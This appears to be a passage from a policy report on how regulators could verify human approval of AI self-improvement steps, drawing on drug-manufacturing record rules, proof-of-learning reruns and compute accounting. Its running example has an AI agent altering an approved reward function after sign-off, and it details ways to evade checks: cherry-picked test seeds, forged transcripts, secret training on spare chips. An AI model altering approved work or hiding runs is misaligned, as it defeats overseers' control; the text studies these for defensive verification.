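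An auditor or regulator with only the hashes can prove that an entry is missing or altered but can't restore it. A regulator with inspection powers therefore has good reason to keep a full copy of the log, perhaps encrypted, or to require a neutral party to keep one. Ojewale and colleagues list a ledger run by a neutral party as one option.

Several states could hold the same commitments without learning much about the developer's work. The developer would have to add random characters to each entry before hashing it, or a foreign agency could hash short guesses such as "approved" and "refused" and see which one matched. The developer should also send one hash per hour or per day, because if it sent one for each approval, a rival could count how many changes it was making.

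Haber and Stornetta's other scheme becomes useful when there are more custodians. The document's hash determines which witnesses must sign and date it, so the developer can't pick friendly ones. If half of all possible witnesses were willing to lie and each stamp needed ten signatures, a forger would have to try about 1,000 versions of a document to get ten liars. With forty signatures per stamp, the forger would have to try about a trillion. Five or six states are too few for this scheme, and it would be simpler for all of them to keep every hash.

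These arrangements can also be combined. Bayer and colleagues suggested that a company could chain its own records and send a summary hash to a group service, which would merge it with others and have random witnesses certify the result. A developer could similarly send its regulator a summary hash every hour, and the regulator could pass one combined hash to other states. Those states could then detect a later rewrite of the log even if the regulator had helped with it. This would not expose a run that the developer never logged.

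### What standards and laws require

No standard or law on logging from 2025 or 2026 appears to require developers to record human approval of self-improvement steps. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, but recording events in a finished system is different from recording who allowed an agent to change its successor. Zhao says the Article 12 requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

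Two standards are meant to fill in the details, but neither was final in June, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reviewed them. The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers logging and comes closer to the subject. It reached the final-draft stage in 2026. Its contents list includes a clause on logging the development of machine learning models "for auditability purposes" and another on human oversight. But no heading mentions approval, and the draft defines auditability in terms of evidence about a system's "operation and use". The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), concerns whether a system works like the version its provider put on the market.

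California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) objects that state laws make developers report incidents without specifying what evidence they must keep. The group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). Regulators could use these disclosures to see where to expect self-improvement steps, but they would still need a record of each approval.

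The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose includes approvals to start large-scale training, along with waivers of normal safeguards. Their format also allows rules about order, such as requiring an approval before any deployment, and a regulator could write the same rule for training runs. In their small working version, whoever runs the approval command types in the name of the person responsible.

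## What can drug manufacturing's rules on records and signatures teach?

A drug company that sells in the United States cannot sign an electronic record just by typing a name into a command. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set conditions for electronic signatures since 1997 because it relies heavily on manufacturers' own records. It needs those records because plants make batches all year, while an inspection lasts days or weeks. Laboratory tests of finished pills help, but they usually destroy the pills tested, and a few good pills do not prove that the rest of a badly mixed batch is good.

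*Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) reports that regulators inspected only 11% of foreign drug plants in 2009, against 40% of domestic ones. Applications to sell a generic drug also rely on the applicant's data. "We depend on that information to be truthful," said Gary Buehler, who headed the FDA's generic drugs office for ten years. A verifier of AI approvals would depend on the developer in much the same way.

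### What Part 11 demands of a signature

eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) is the US government's current online text of the FDA rule known as 21 CFR Part 11. The rule sets the conditions under which the FDA will accept an electronic record in place of paper, while other regulations specify which steps in a factory need a signature. A rule on AI approval would need to specify both which steps require a signature and what makes an electronic record of it acceptable.

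Part 11 requires an *audit trail*, a computer-generated, time-stamped record of every creation, change and deletion of other records. Changes must leave the earlier information readable, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the records it covers and show it to the FDA on request. If someone at an AI developer wrote an approval on Tuesday and dated it Monday, an accurate audit trail would show that it was written on Tuesday. Part 11 also calls for software that enforces the order of steps where appropriate.

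Each signature must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". The stated meaning could help a verifier a good deal. When the manager in the running example signs for the new reward function, she may mean that she has read the code, or that she allows the run because a colleague has read it. If the record contains an approval but no signed review, the verifier has grounds to suspect that the approval was nominal.

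Companies must also link each signature to its record so that nobody can move it to another record "by ordinary means". A signed hash of the file does this well. But Part 11 does not require cryptography for a *closed system*, where the people responsible for the records also control access to them. It also never requires companies to store hashes with an outsider. A dishonest administrator could therefore still rewrite the records.

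An electronic signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two identification components, such as a user code and a password. It belongs to one person, whose identity the company has checked, and nobody else should be able to use it unless at least two people collude. A developer that stored the manager's credentials where an agent could reach them would not meet this requirement.

However, in one continuous session, only the first signature needs both components, and later ones need just one. A manager with sixty requests could sign the first with her user code and password, then the other fifty-nine with her password alone. All sixty signatures would comply with the rule even if she had not read any of the requests.

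### ALCOA

Inspectors sum up what they expect of a record in the acronym ALCOA. A record should be *attributable* (it shows who did the work), *legible*, *contemporaneous* (the person made it while doing the work), *original* (the first recording or a verified copy) and *accurate*. The extended version, ALCOA+, adds *complete* (it includes failed and repeated tests), *consistent* (its dates follow a sensible sequence), *enduring* and *available*. Some companies and regulators now add *traceable* (a reader can follow the data and every change to it from beginning to end).

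Eban saw the principles applied at a contract laboratory in New Jersey. Staff recorded results in black ink, and a checker verified them in red. The laboratory banned correction fluid, never discarded data, and required an investigation before anyone could dismiss a test result.

An approval log can meet most of these standards by itself, but completeness and accuracy require outside evidence. An entry such as "I examined the reward function" may be false even if it is legible, original and recorded on time.

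### The Qualified Person

European law makes a named individual responsible for every drug batch. The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a company to have at least one Qualified Person at its disposal before it can get a manufacturing licence. The Qualified Person must normally have completed a university course of four years or more in pharmacy, chemistry or a related science, and have two years' practical experience in licensed companies. This person certifies in a register that the company made and checked each batch as the law and the product's authorization require. Inspectors may consult that register for at least five years.

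The national authority must register or approve the Qualified Person, according to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*. The authority can also suspend a Qualified Person who faces disciplinary proceedings for neglecting their duties. A company that unexpectedly replaces its Qualified Person must tell the authority immediately, so it can't quietly switch to a more willing signer, as an AI developer still can. However, the Qualified Person is not necessarily independent, since the directive lets a licence holder with the right qualifications do the job personally.

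The Qualified Person does not examine everything either. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the guideline on releasing batches, lists three things the Qualified Person must personally ensure: that the licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification is entered in the register. Trained staff or outside firms may carry out another 21 checks, including whether all records are complete and whether odd test results have been properly investigated. The Qualified Person may rely on the company's quality system for these checks, but needs continuing assurance that this reliance is justified, and must know in detail the steps for which they take responsibility.

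An approver facing thousands of AI-driven changes would have to delegate in a similar way. She could take responsibility for a system of reviewers without reading every line herself, provided she regularly checked whether the reviewers did. Her signature would then be evidence about the review system, so the verifier would need the reviewers' own records to establish that somebody had examined a particular change.

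The legal basis is about to change. *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, gives 23 December 2026 as the date for the EU's new pharmaceutical law. *EU Pharma Package* explains that the law will replace the 2001 directive, with transition periods.

### The revision of Annexes 11 and 22

Annex 11 of the EU's manufacturing guidelines covers computer systems and is roughly Europe's counterpart to Part 11. A draft revision strengthens the controls on audit trails, electronic signatures and system security, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The draft is 19 pages long, up from five in the 2011 version (Bioprocess Online, 2025). European inspectors planned to finish the revision in the last quarter of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA new plans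 for the EU GMP guide*.

The new Annex 22, on artificial intelligence, would keep generative AI out of "critical" uses, those that directly affect patients' safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, and GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* reports that many respondents opposed a flat ban on particular technologies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather evidence on possible safeguards. The questions listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* included how much human oversight such systems would still need and whether that oversight would be enough. According to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the inspectors were to send the Commission a final text by the end of 2026. It was still a draft on 4 November, when the compliance consultant Sachin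 Bhandari reviewed it in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

Under the draft, a company that tests a model less because a person makes the final decision must monitor that person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". This clause is directly relevant to AI approvals because it means the company can't simply assume that the human check works. According to Bhandari, companies are usually used to validating software but have much less experience of proving that a human reviewer is consistent.

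Bhandari also describes a client whose quality team approved an AI tool's risk ratings one at a time. The tool had learned from a plant that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. There it found no words such as "sterile" and rated every incident medium or low, although some were high-risk. Each rating looked plausible to the people who approved it. The error emerged only when Bhandari's review compared several months of ratings. An AI developer's approvers could make the same mistake with a long series of small, reasonable-looking edits to a reward function, so a verifier should examine approvals together as well as individually.

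### How companies get round the rules

Sharing a login is probably the simplest way to evade these rules. If five analysts use one account, the audit trail can't show which of them took a given action. Inspectors compare the list of accounts with the list of staff and look for signatures on days when the supposed signer was away. At an AI developer, they would also have to check which AI agents could use a person's account.

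An analyst with administrator rights may switch off the audit trail, run some tests and switch it on again. This can leave a gap in the file numbers, or a mismatch between the audit trail and the instrument's own memory. Some laboratories avoid the problem by giving administrator rights only to people with no stake in the results. The same separation would make sense for an approval log, so a manager with a launch date to meet should not administer it.

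Backdating is easier on paper, but it is also possible on a computer if someone can reset the clock. Inspectors check a suspicious entry against records its author didn't control, such as logs of door access, deliveries and machine use.

Some companies also repeat a failed test until it passes and report only the pass. Suppose a bad batch has a one-in-five chance of passing a purity test. If a laboratory tests it ten times and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. To catch this, inspectors count the raw files on the instrument and compare them with the reported results. An AI agent preparing an approval file could similarly run a safety test with ten random seeds and attach only the best result. A verifier would need the computing records of every test, including those the agent left out.

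### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy Laboratories was India's largest drugmaker when its head of research, Rajinder Kumar, assigned Dinesh Thakur on 18 August 2004 to find out how much of the company's test data was genuine. Thakur was an engineer in charge of research information. The World Health Organization had just found identical results for different patients in trials run by a Ranbaxy contractor.

Eban, who drew on more than 1,000 confidential company documents, reports that Thakur's team found Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products it had won approval for and sold in Brazil since 2000. Staff told the team that officials had forged and backdated a written procedure, then aged the paper overnight in a "steam room" to fool regulators. In late 2004 Kumar told members of the board that data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries were partly fabricated, and he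 resigned within two days.

In December 2004, the FDA inspected Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib and found nothing wrong. Thakur left in April 2005, after the company accused him of visiting pornographic sites at work. Thakur said the IT department had planted his computer's address in the search records. If that is right, the company could falsify electronic logs as well as paper records meant for regulators.

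That August, Thakur wrote to regulators under a false name, and later spoke to the FDA by telephone. The FDA planned new inspections. In an internal memo, it advised inspectors to collect documents the same day they requested them, because their informant had said Ranbaxy fabricated papers overnight. But the FDA followed its usual practice for foreign inspections and gave the company almost three months' notice. In January 2006, Thakur warned that senior managers were staying at the plants to create documents.

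Inspectors returned to Paonta Sahib on 20 February 2006 and stayed five days. Staff routinely discarded raw data, and a written company procedure allowed it. Climate-controlled chambers held drug samples with no logbooks to identify them. The inspectors took samples of Sotret, an acne drug, and FDA tests showed that it degraded long before its expiry date. The two inspections were only 14 months apart, and Eban says the results differed because the second team knew from Thakur's information where to look.

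The penalties took much longer. Armed investigators searched Ranbaxy's American headquarters on 14 February 2007, and Thakur filed a whistleblower lawsuit that year. In 2008 the FDA stopped imports of 30 drugs from two Indian plants. A court-enforced agreement in January 2012 barred several plants from supplying the US market until Ranbaxy proved the quality of their drugs.

On 13 May 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felony charges, but prosecutors charged no executives. The subsidiary admitted distributing adulterated drugs, failing to file required reports and making false statements to the FDA, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). The company agreed to pay $500 million, with $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million for civil claims, according to HHS-OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy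 Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Thakur received about $48.6 million of that total, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*.

In November 2011, the FDA had let Ranbaxy keep its exclusive rights to sell generic Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, and the company sold $600 million worth in six months. Its profit was lower than its sales, but the comparison suggests that even a record penalty may not deter a company with a valuable product.

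Another Ranbaxy executive, Kathy Spreen, had become suspicious without any inside information. Blood test results for two of the company's drugs matched those for the brand-name versions almost perfectly, and real measurements vary more than that. She repeatedly asked for the underlying data but never received it. A verifier could look for the same unnatural regularity in approval records, such as reviews that all last exactly fifteen minutes.

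### A model approval record

The table shows what a record for the new reward function might contain under rules like these. In this invented example, the manager has both read the file and approved it.

| Field | Entry | Drug rule it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Step | New reward function for the successor model | Product name on a batch certificate |
| Exact version | Hash of the 400-line file | Batch number; link between signature and record |
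| Proposed by | The agent's identity and model version, and the engineer who gave it the task | Attributable records |
| Permitted use | One training run, from a named checkpoint, within seven days | Product's authorization |
| Tests | Twelve run, eleven passed, one failed; all results attached | Complete records |
| Review | Manager's printed name; Tuesday 10:55; "I read the whole file and all the test results" | Stated meaning of signature |
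| Approval | Manager's printed name; Tuesday 11:00; "I permit this run" and her reasons | Stated meaning of signature |
| Authority | Her entry on a list of approvers held by the regulator | Registration of the Qualified Person |
| Later changes | Tuesday 19:20: agent altered two lines; file no longer matches the hash | Audit trail; report of deviations |
| Status | Run blocked until the manager signs for the new version | Quarantine |

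Drug regulators have already faced the question raised by the last two rows. Under Annex 16, a Qualified Person may certify a batch despite an unexpected departure from the approved process, if the product still meets its registered specifications and an investigation finds a negligible effect on quality and safety. A reward function has no registered specification, and two altered lines could reverse what it rewards. Requiring a new signature for every new hash would be safer, and rereading two lines would normally take the manager a few minutes.

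Drug companies certify a batch after making it and before selling it, and a developer could add a similar second signature. The manager would still approve the run in advance, because the red line covers the training itself, but the resulting checkpoint would stay in quarantine until she had seen its test results.

### How far the comparison holds

Drug regulators can check records against the product, because a drug that degrades too early exposes a false record of its quality. The FDA's tests of Sotret contradicted Ranbaxy's paperwork, and the EU requires a full laboratory analysis of each imported batch unless the EU has a suitable agreement with the exporting country. A model checkpoint is easier to sample than a batch of pills, since every copy is identical. But its behaviour is weak evidence of approval, because a model trained without permission may pass every test that an approved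 one would.

Drug manufacturers fix their processes in advance, and this part of the comparison mostly fails for AI development. A drug's authorization describes how the company will make and test it, so an inspector can look for departures from that description. At an AI developer, each self-improvement step is itself a departure from what came before. A regulator could instead fix the approval procedure, including the list of approvers, required tests and forms of signature, and inspect for departures from that. Drug companies alter established processes through a procedure called change control. After discovering the faulty ratings, Bhandari's client began to require a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it had not been trained on. But change control suits a process that changes occasionally, and some AI developers may make thousands of changes a day.

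European drug inspectors may enter a licensed manufacturer's premises "at any time". Legislators could give AI inspectors the same right, though it would be much less useful if they had to give three months' notice. A power to block sales would have less effect on an AI developer than on Ranbaxy, which had to sell a drug to earn anything from it. An AI developer can use an unapproved model to help develop the next one without selling anything, so its regulator would also need the power to stop internal use.

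## Can training records show which model was trained, and from what?

A checkpoint is a long list of numbers, and neither inspecting it nor testing the model reveals much about how it was trained. In *OVIG*, for example, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tampered with the training of an image classifier to make it mislabel chosen pictures. The tampering worked for all ten pictures they tried, but the classifier's accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

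In the running example, the manager approved one version of a reward function, and the agent rewrote two lines of it before Wednesday's run. To find out which version ran, a verifier could use the *training transcript*, the full record of the run's code, data, settings, random seeds and checkpoints. With that record and enough chips, the verifier can repeat part of the run and check whether it produces the same weights.

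### Rerunning part of a run

Repeating the whole training run costs as much as the original did. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

Reading the developer's training statistics takes far less work, but a dishonest developer can fake them. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) filled in the later part of some training logs with figures from earlier in the same run, plus a little noise. Three statistical detectors did barely better than chance at distinguishing these logs from genuine ones.

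The compromise is to rerun short, randomly chosen stretches of training. Jia and colleagues introduced this idea in 2021 as *proof-of-learning*, a way to settle who owns a model. The real owner has the checkpoints from training, while a thief has only the finished weights and would have to invent a history, which is pointless if it costs more than training a model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to rules on large training runs. This is harder because a state that has broken a treaty already holds the true transcript and may be willing to pay twice the cost of training for a convincing false one.

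The check works roughly like this:

1. Before the run, the developer lodges hashes of the code, data and settings with someone outside the company.
2. During the run, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, perhaps every 100 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), and records which data the model saw in between.
3. After the run, the developer lodges a hash that covers all the checkpoints.
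4. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
5. For each one, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, runs the committed code on the committed data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the transcript.

The verifier must pick segments only after the developer has submitted all its records. Nguyen and colleagues note that if the verifier reveals its choices during training, a developer that has seen the last one can fake the rest of the run without risk of being caught. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) proposes basing the choice on a public random value that appears only after the developer has sealed its records.

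They also warn that saving the weights alone isn't enough. A checkpoint has to include the position in the data, the state of the random-number generator, and the running averages that help determine the next adjustment to the weights. Without these, even an honestly reported run may fail the check.

### False transcripts

According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a verifier has to establish that the declared run produces the declared weights and that nobody can make up a different record that leads to the same weights. After 2021, researchers found ways to cheat on both requirements. A developer could pick a starting point close to the result it wanted, or craft and reorder the data to push the weights in a chosen direction. It could also splice the records of two runs together, so that most of the second run's history disappeared.

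Choi and colleagues countered the first two tricks by calculating the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer no longer chooses either. Changing one bit of one example produces a completely different order, which prevents the developer from arranging examples in advance to steer the weights.

The verifier can detect a splice because a model does slightly better on examples it has just trained on. After a splice, the model shows no such improvement on the data that supposedly came before. Testing 1% of the data in every segment, along with the check on data order, takes about 1.3% of the computing used for the original training. The main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. This memory test can't reveal extra data that the developer never declared, because the verifier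 doesn't know which examples to try. Rerunning a segment can reveal it, but only if the verifier picks the right segment.

Dishonest code is harder to detect. Baker and colleagues describe a program that looks like training code but copies in weights computed elsewhere and hidden in the supposed training data. A rerun would still reproduce the recorded result, so somebody has to read the code, or at least check that it has the structure of genuine training. In the running example, that is partly the manager's job, so the rerun is better evidence if her approval was substantive.

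### How many segments to rerun

Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier reruns *k* of them at random. The chance that all *k* are genuine is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are false and the verifier reruns 300, the chance of detecting at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This formula allows the same segment to be picked twice, so the chance is slightly higher without repeats. The table gives the chance of detection, without repeats, for a run of 10,000 segments.

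| Segments rerun | Share of the run | 1,000 false segments | 100 false segments | 1 false segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3% | 96% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 3% | over 99.9% | 95% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 30% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 30% |

If only one of the 10,000 segments is false, the verifier would have to rerun 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiments roughly match the formula. When a tenth of each run was fabricated and ten segments were rerun, between 31% and 49% of the false runs passed, depending on the type of network. The formula predicts at most 35%. The networks were tiny, with at most 500,000 weights.

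These odds are good enough for a regulator who wants to know whether a developer broadly trained a model as declared. They are much less suitable for checking the red line, because one unapproved step breaks it. The odds also depend on how much of the run the change affects. If the agent's two new lines alter most of the scores, nearly every segment will fail and a handful of reruns will expose the change. If the lines matter only in rare cases, only the segments containing those cases will fail.

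The worst case for the verifier is a change confined to one segment, such as a batch of undeclared examples. Later segments start from the altered weights but follow the approved procedure, so they pass. Such a change can still be serious. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a few examples are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

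Targeting suspicious segments instead of choosing at random helps only sometimes. Xia and colleagues directed more of the checks to steps where the developer's log showed unusual jumps. When the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, had been tampered with, this cut audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another, with the same chance of hitting a bad step. Skipped steps left few unusual signs in the log, and audits for them could take 38% longer than with random choices. The developer also writes the log, so it can smooth out the jumps.

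A low chance of detection may still deter cheating if the penalty is high. If the chance is 3%, deterring an unapproved step worth $1 million to the developer requires a penalty of more than $33 million. For a step worth $1 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $33 billion, which few regulators could collect.

### Tying the approval to the run

*How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 comparison of eight proposals for monitoring AI under international agreements, finds that four would have an authority approve training in advance and four, not all the same ones, include cryptographic proof of training. An approval rule needs both, along with a way to connect the approval to the proof.

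The developer can link an approval to a training run by creating one *configuration* file that lists the hashes of everything that determines the result: the training code, reward function, dataset, starting checkpoint, settings and method for choosing seeds. The manager then includes that file's hash in the signed approval. Xia and colleagues' system already puts the hash of an agreed specification in the record of every training step. If the developer used the approved configuration as that specification, every step could be traced to one approval.

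A verifier could then check that:

- the hash in the approval matches the configuration file, and the approval came first
- every step's record contains the same hash
- rerunning randomly chosen segments with the files listed in the configuration gives the recorded checkpoints
- each segment starts from the weights that the previous one ended with, and the last checkpoint is the model the developer actually uses

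A developer could record the approved file's hash for a run that used the agent's rewritten file. Rerunning the training tests whether the recorded hash matches the file that was used. The final check needs only hashes, so the verifier can apply it to all 10,000 segments. Without this check, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a developer could submit records from one run and the model from another.

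The seed can also link the run to the approval's date. Choi and colleagues' formula combines the dataset's hash with a random number the developer chooses. If the developer replaced that number with the timestamping service's signature on the approval, which nobody can know before the service issues it, the seed would show that the run began after the approval.

A rule would also have to specify which runs need a configuration file. Nguyen and colleagues let researchers experiment freely and post a "blueprint" only for runs they want verified. That is sensible for checking published science, but the red line would also cover unposted experiments if an AI agent ran them to improve a model.

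#### When settings change during the run

Engineers often adjust large training runs while they are under way. Suppose the model's error suddenly rises, so the team goes back 400 steps and halves the learning rate. A verifier who reruns a later segment with the approved settings will get different weights, and can't tell from that alone whether the team fixed a fault or evaded the rule.

The manager could approve in advance a procedure for predictable problems, such as "if the error doubles, go back up to 500 steps and halve the learning rate, at most twice". The verifier can check whether the team followed it. For any other change, the developer should pause the run and write a new configuration that names the old one, the checkpoint and the new settings. Training would resume only after the manager approved the new configuration. The transcript would consist of several stretches, each with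 its own approval. It should also include the abandoned 400 steps, because otherwise a developer could use restarts to remove awkward parts of the record.

Pausing thousands of chips is expensive, so developers would be tempted to write procedures so broad that they amount to blanket approval.

Some changes don't need a new approval because they can't affect the result. Donaghy and colleagues built their data system so that the model trains on the same examples in the same order however many chips it uses. An operator could therefore replace broken chips or change the number of machines without altering what the manager approved.

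### Chips that give different answers

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and over many training steps the differences can accumulate. An honest developer and an honest verifier may therefore end up with slightly different weights.

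One solution is to accept small differences, but a generous margin can let cheating go undetected. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a segment passed although the last 15 of its 50 steps were fake. Su and colleagues measured how far honest reruns differ on ten GPUs, the chips commonly used for AI training, and based their margin on the results. They compare *gradients*, the raw signals for adjusting the weights, because later processing can shrink the signs of tampering. When each rerun covered 2,000 steps, every targeted attack on the language model Qwen3-4B could stay within the margin of an older method that compares weights, but none succeeded under the new method.

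With five checkers each rerunning 5% of the steps, the method would add 14.3% in computing overhead. But the overhead test trained only about 25 million of the model's four billion weights. The margin also may not carry over to very different chips or training methods.

Donaghy and colleagues removed the differences. They trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, using software that forces every chip to add and round the same way, which slows training. Anyone can rerun any step on ordinary hardware and should get exactly the same bits. Because one machine could not feasibly repeat the whole run, they propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. This could eventually cover every segment, which would solve the sampling problem, but it depends on publishing all the data and checkpoints.

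Xia and colleagues also reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on larger models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, though they trained only small add-ons and kept the main weights fixed. All of these tests were far smaller than a leading developer's largest runs. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still described the defences against false transcripts as heuristic, meaning they stop known tricks but may not stop new ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review, rates proof-of-learning for treaties as "requires R&D".

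### A system that signs its records

A verifier who trusts the operator of the training system may not need to rerun the training. For *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform where users upload a dataset, a model and settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment and signs a record of the software, the settings, and hashes of the inputs and outputs. Anyone with the record can later check whether a given dataset or model is the one it describes. Adding the hash of a human approval to the signed inputs would be a small change.

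The tests ran on one computer with an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card. Training took between 13 and 231 seconds, and making the record took about 0.4 seconds per run. That is about 3% of the shortest run and less than 0.2% of the longest. Hashing a frontier model's checkpoints would take longer, since each may be terabytes in size.

The platform achieves this by restricting users to prepared TensorFlow programs for sorting data into categories or predicting numbers. Users can't run their own code because they might use it to falsify the record. AI developers constantly rewrite their training code, so they could hardly work this way. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and acknowledge the trade-off between strong guarantees and developers' freedom.

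A signature from the platform is also only as trustworthy as the platform's operator. A developer that runs the platform itself can sign a false record. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

### Training on the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model with a reward function, and the data are the model's own attempts at tasks. Those attempts don't exist before the run, so nobody can lodge a hash of them in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to this kind of training, and Shavit left this case as an open problem.

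A developer could instead record every attempt, environment response and score during training. The verifier could run the approved reward function on a sample of recorded attempts and check whether it gives the recorded scores. This would be a fairly direct test of whether the agent's two altered lines were in use. If another AI model does the scoring, the configuration must also include that model's hash.

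The verifier would still need to know that the attempts were genuine and that the developer hadn't left any out. In a closed simulation, the verifier can have the model repeat an attempt. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how engineers made a language model produce identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, with a slowdown of about 62%. Another team reduced the slowdown to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

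A verifier can't rerun a live environment. If the agent practised on real websites, the pages may have changed since, and a person who answered its email might answer differently today. The developer can record the responses, and independent records of the network traffic would help the verifier check them, as they did for the coding agents in Dai and colleagues' experiments. Without independent records, the verifier has to take the developer's word for part of the data.

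### Secret code and data

Rerunning a segment requires the developer's code, data and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Su and colleagues' method does not keep these private during an audit. Cryptographers have designed proofs that can show training followed certain rules without revealing the data, but Su and colleagues consider them too resource-intensive for routine use on large models.

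Shavit proposes a *trusted cluster*, a small set of chips that the developer and verifier both trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of its files. It later loads the files themselves into the cluster, which checks that they match the hashes, reruns the chosen training segments and reports only whether they passed. The cluster's chips must be similar enough to the developer's to give comparable results, unless the training software produces the same results on all chips.

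*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls computing facilities that rival states both trust "a tall order". MIRI's *Summary* of that report still lists trusted computing as a goal for research in 2026. A domestic regulator has an easier task, because the law could let the regulator's own staff handle the files under a duty of secrecy.

### Improvements without training

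A training transcript won't show improvements that leave the weights alone, such as better tools, because there are no new checkpoints to compare.

The developer can still put all the surrounding software into one package and include the package's hash in an approval. This shows which version the manager approved, but the verifier also needs evidence of which version was running at any given time. An edit may last only an hour, and the software may look the same before and after it.

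*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to scan all requests to AI models from people and programs, and the models' answers, for signs of forbidden research. A verifier could use the same method to look for agents improving other AI systems. According to the paper, adding AI research to the scanners that many companies already use should be easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the scanners cover everything would be very hard. Training transcripts have the same weakness, since a developer can train a model on other chips and keep no transcript.

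## Can data-centre monitoring reveal a training run that nobody approved?

Training takes chips and electricity whether or not anyone records it. In *compute accounting*, a verifier looks for unrecorded runs by listing every large stock of AI chips and asking the developer to explain all the time those chips spent working. Time that the developer can't explain may have gone into a run that nobody approved.

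Baker and colleagues chose to count chips because electricity has too many other uses, while algorithms and data are small enough for a developer to hide easily. They give the verifier four tasks: check that the developer describes its declared work accurately, check that this work follows the rules, look for undeclared work at known data centres, and look for undeclared data centres. An accurate account of the chips doesn't prove approval, because a developer could openly declare a use of AI and hope nobody notices that it "lacked a required approval".

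A developer that wants to cheat will do so where monitoring is weakest. If monitoring catches 95% of secret runs at declared sites but only 10% at hidden ones, the developer will use a hidden site and have a 10% chance of being caught.

### Balancing the account

Take an invented data centre with 10,000 chips. In a week of 168 hours, they can supply 1.68 million chip-hours.

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
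| Approved training run (4,000 chips for 120 hours) | 480,000 |
| Answering customers' requests (5,000 chips all week) | 840,000 |
| Small experiments (800 chips for 160 hours) | 128,000 |
| Declared repairs and idle time | 180,000 |
| Unexplained | 52,000 |
| Total | 1,680,000 |

The unexplained time is about 3% of the total, equal to 310 chips working all week. Its significance depends on how accurate the other figures are. If the verifier can estimate the site's total work only to within 5%, the margin of error is 84,000 chip-hours. An agent that trained a secret copy of the model on 200 chips for five days would use 24,000 chip-hours, which is within that margin.

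The developer could also hide a run by exaggerating how long the declared work takes. If an efficient version of the approved run takes 100 hours on 4,000 chips and the developer declares 120, it gains 80,000 chip-hours for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifier look for declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, chips that use more power than their declared work needs, and patterns of power use that don't match that work.

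### Reading the power supply

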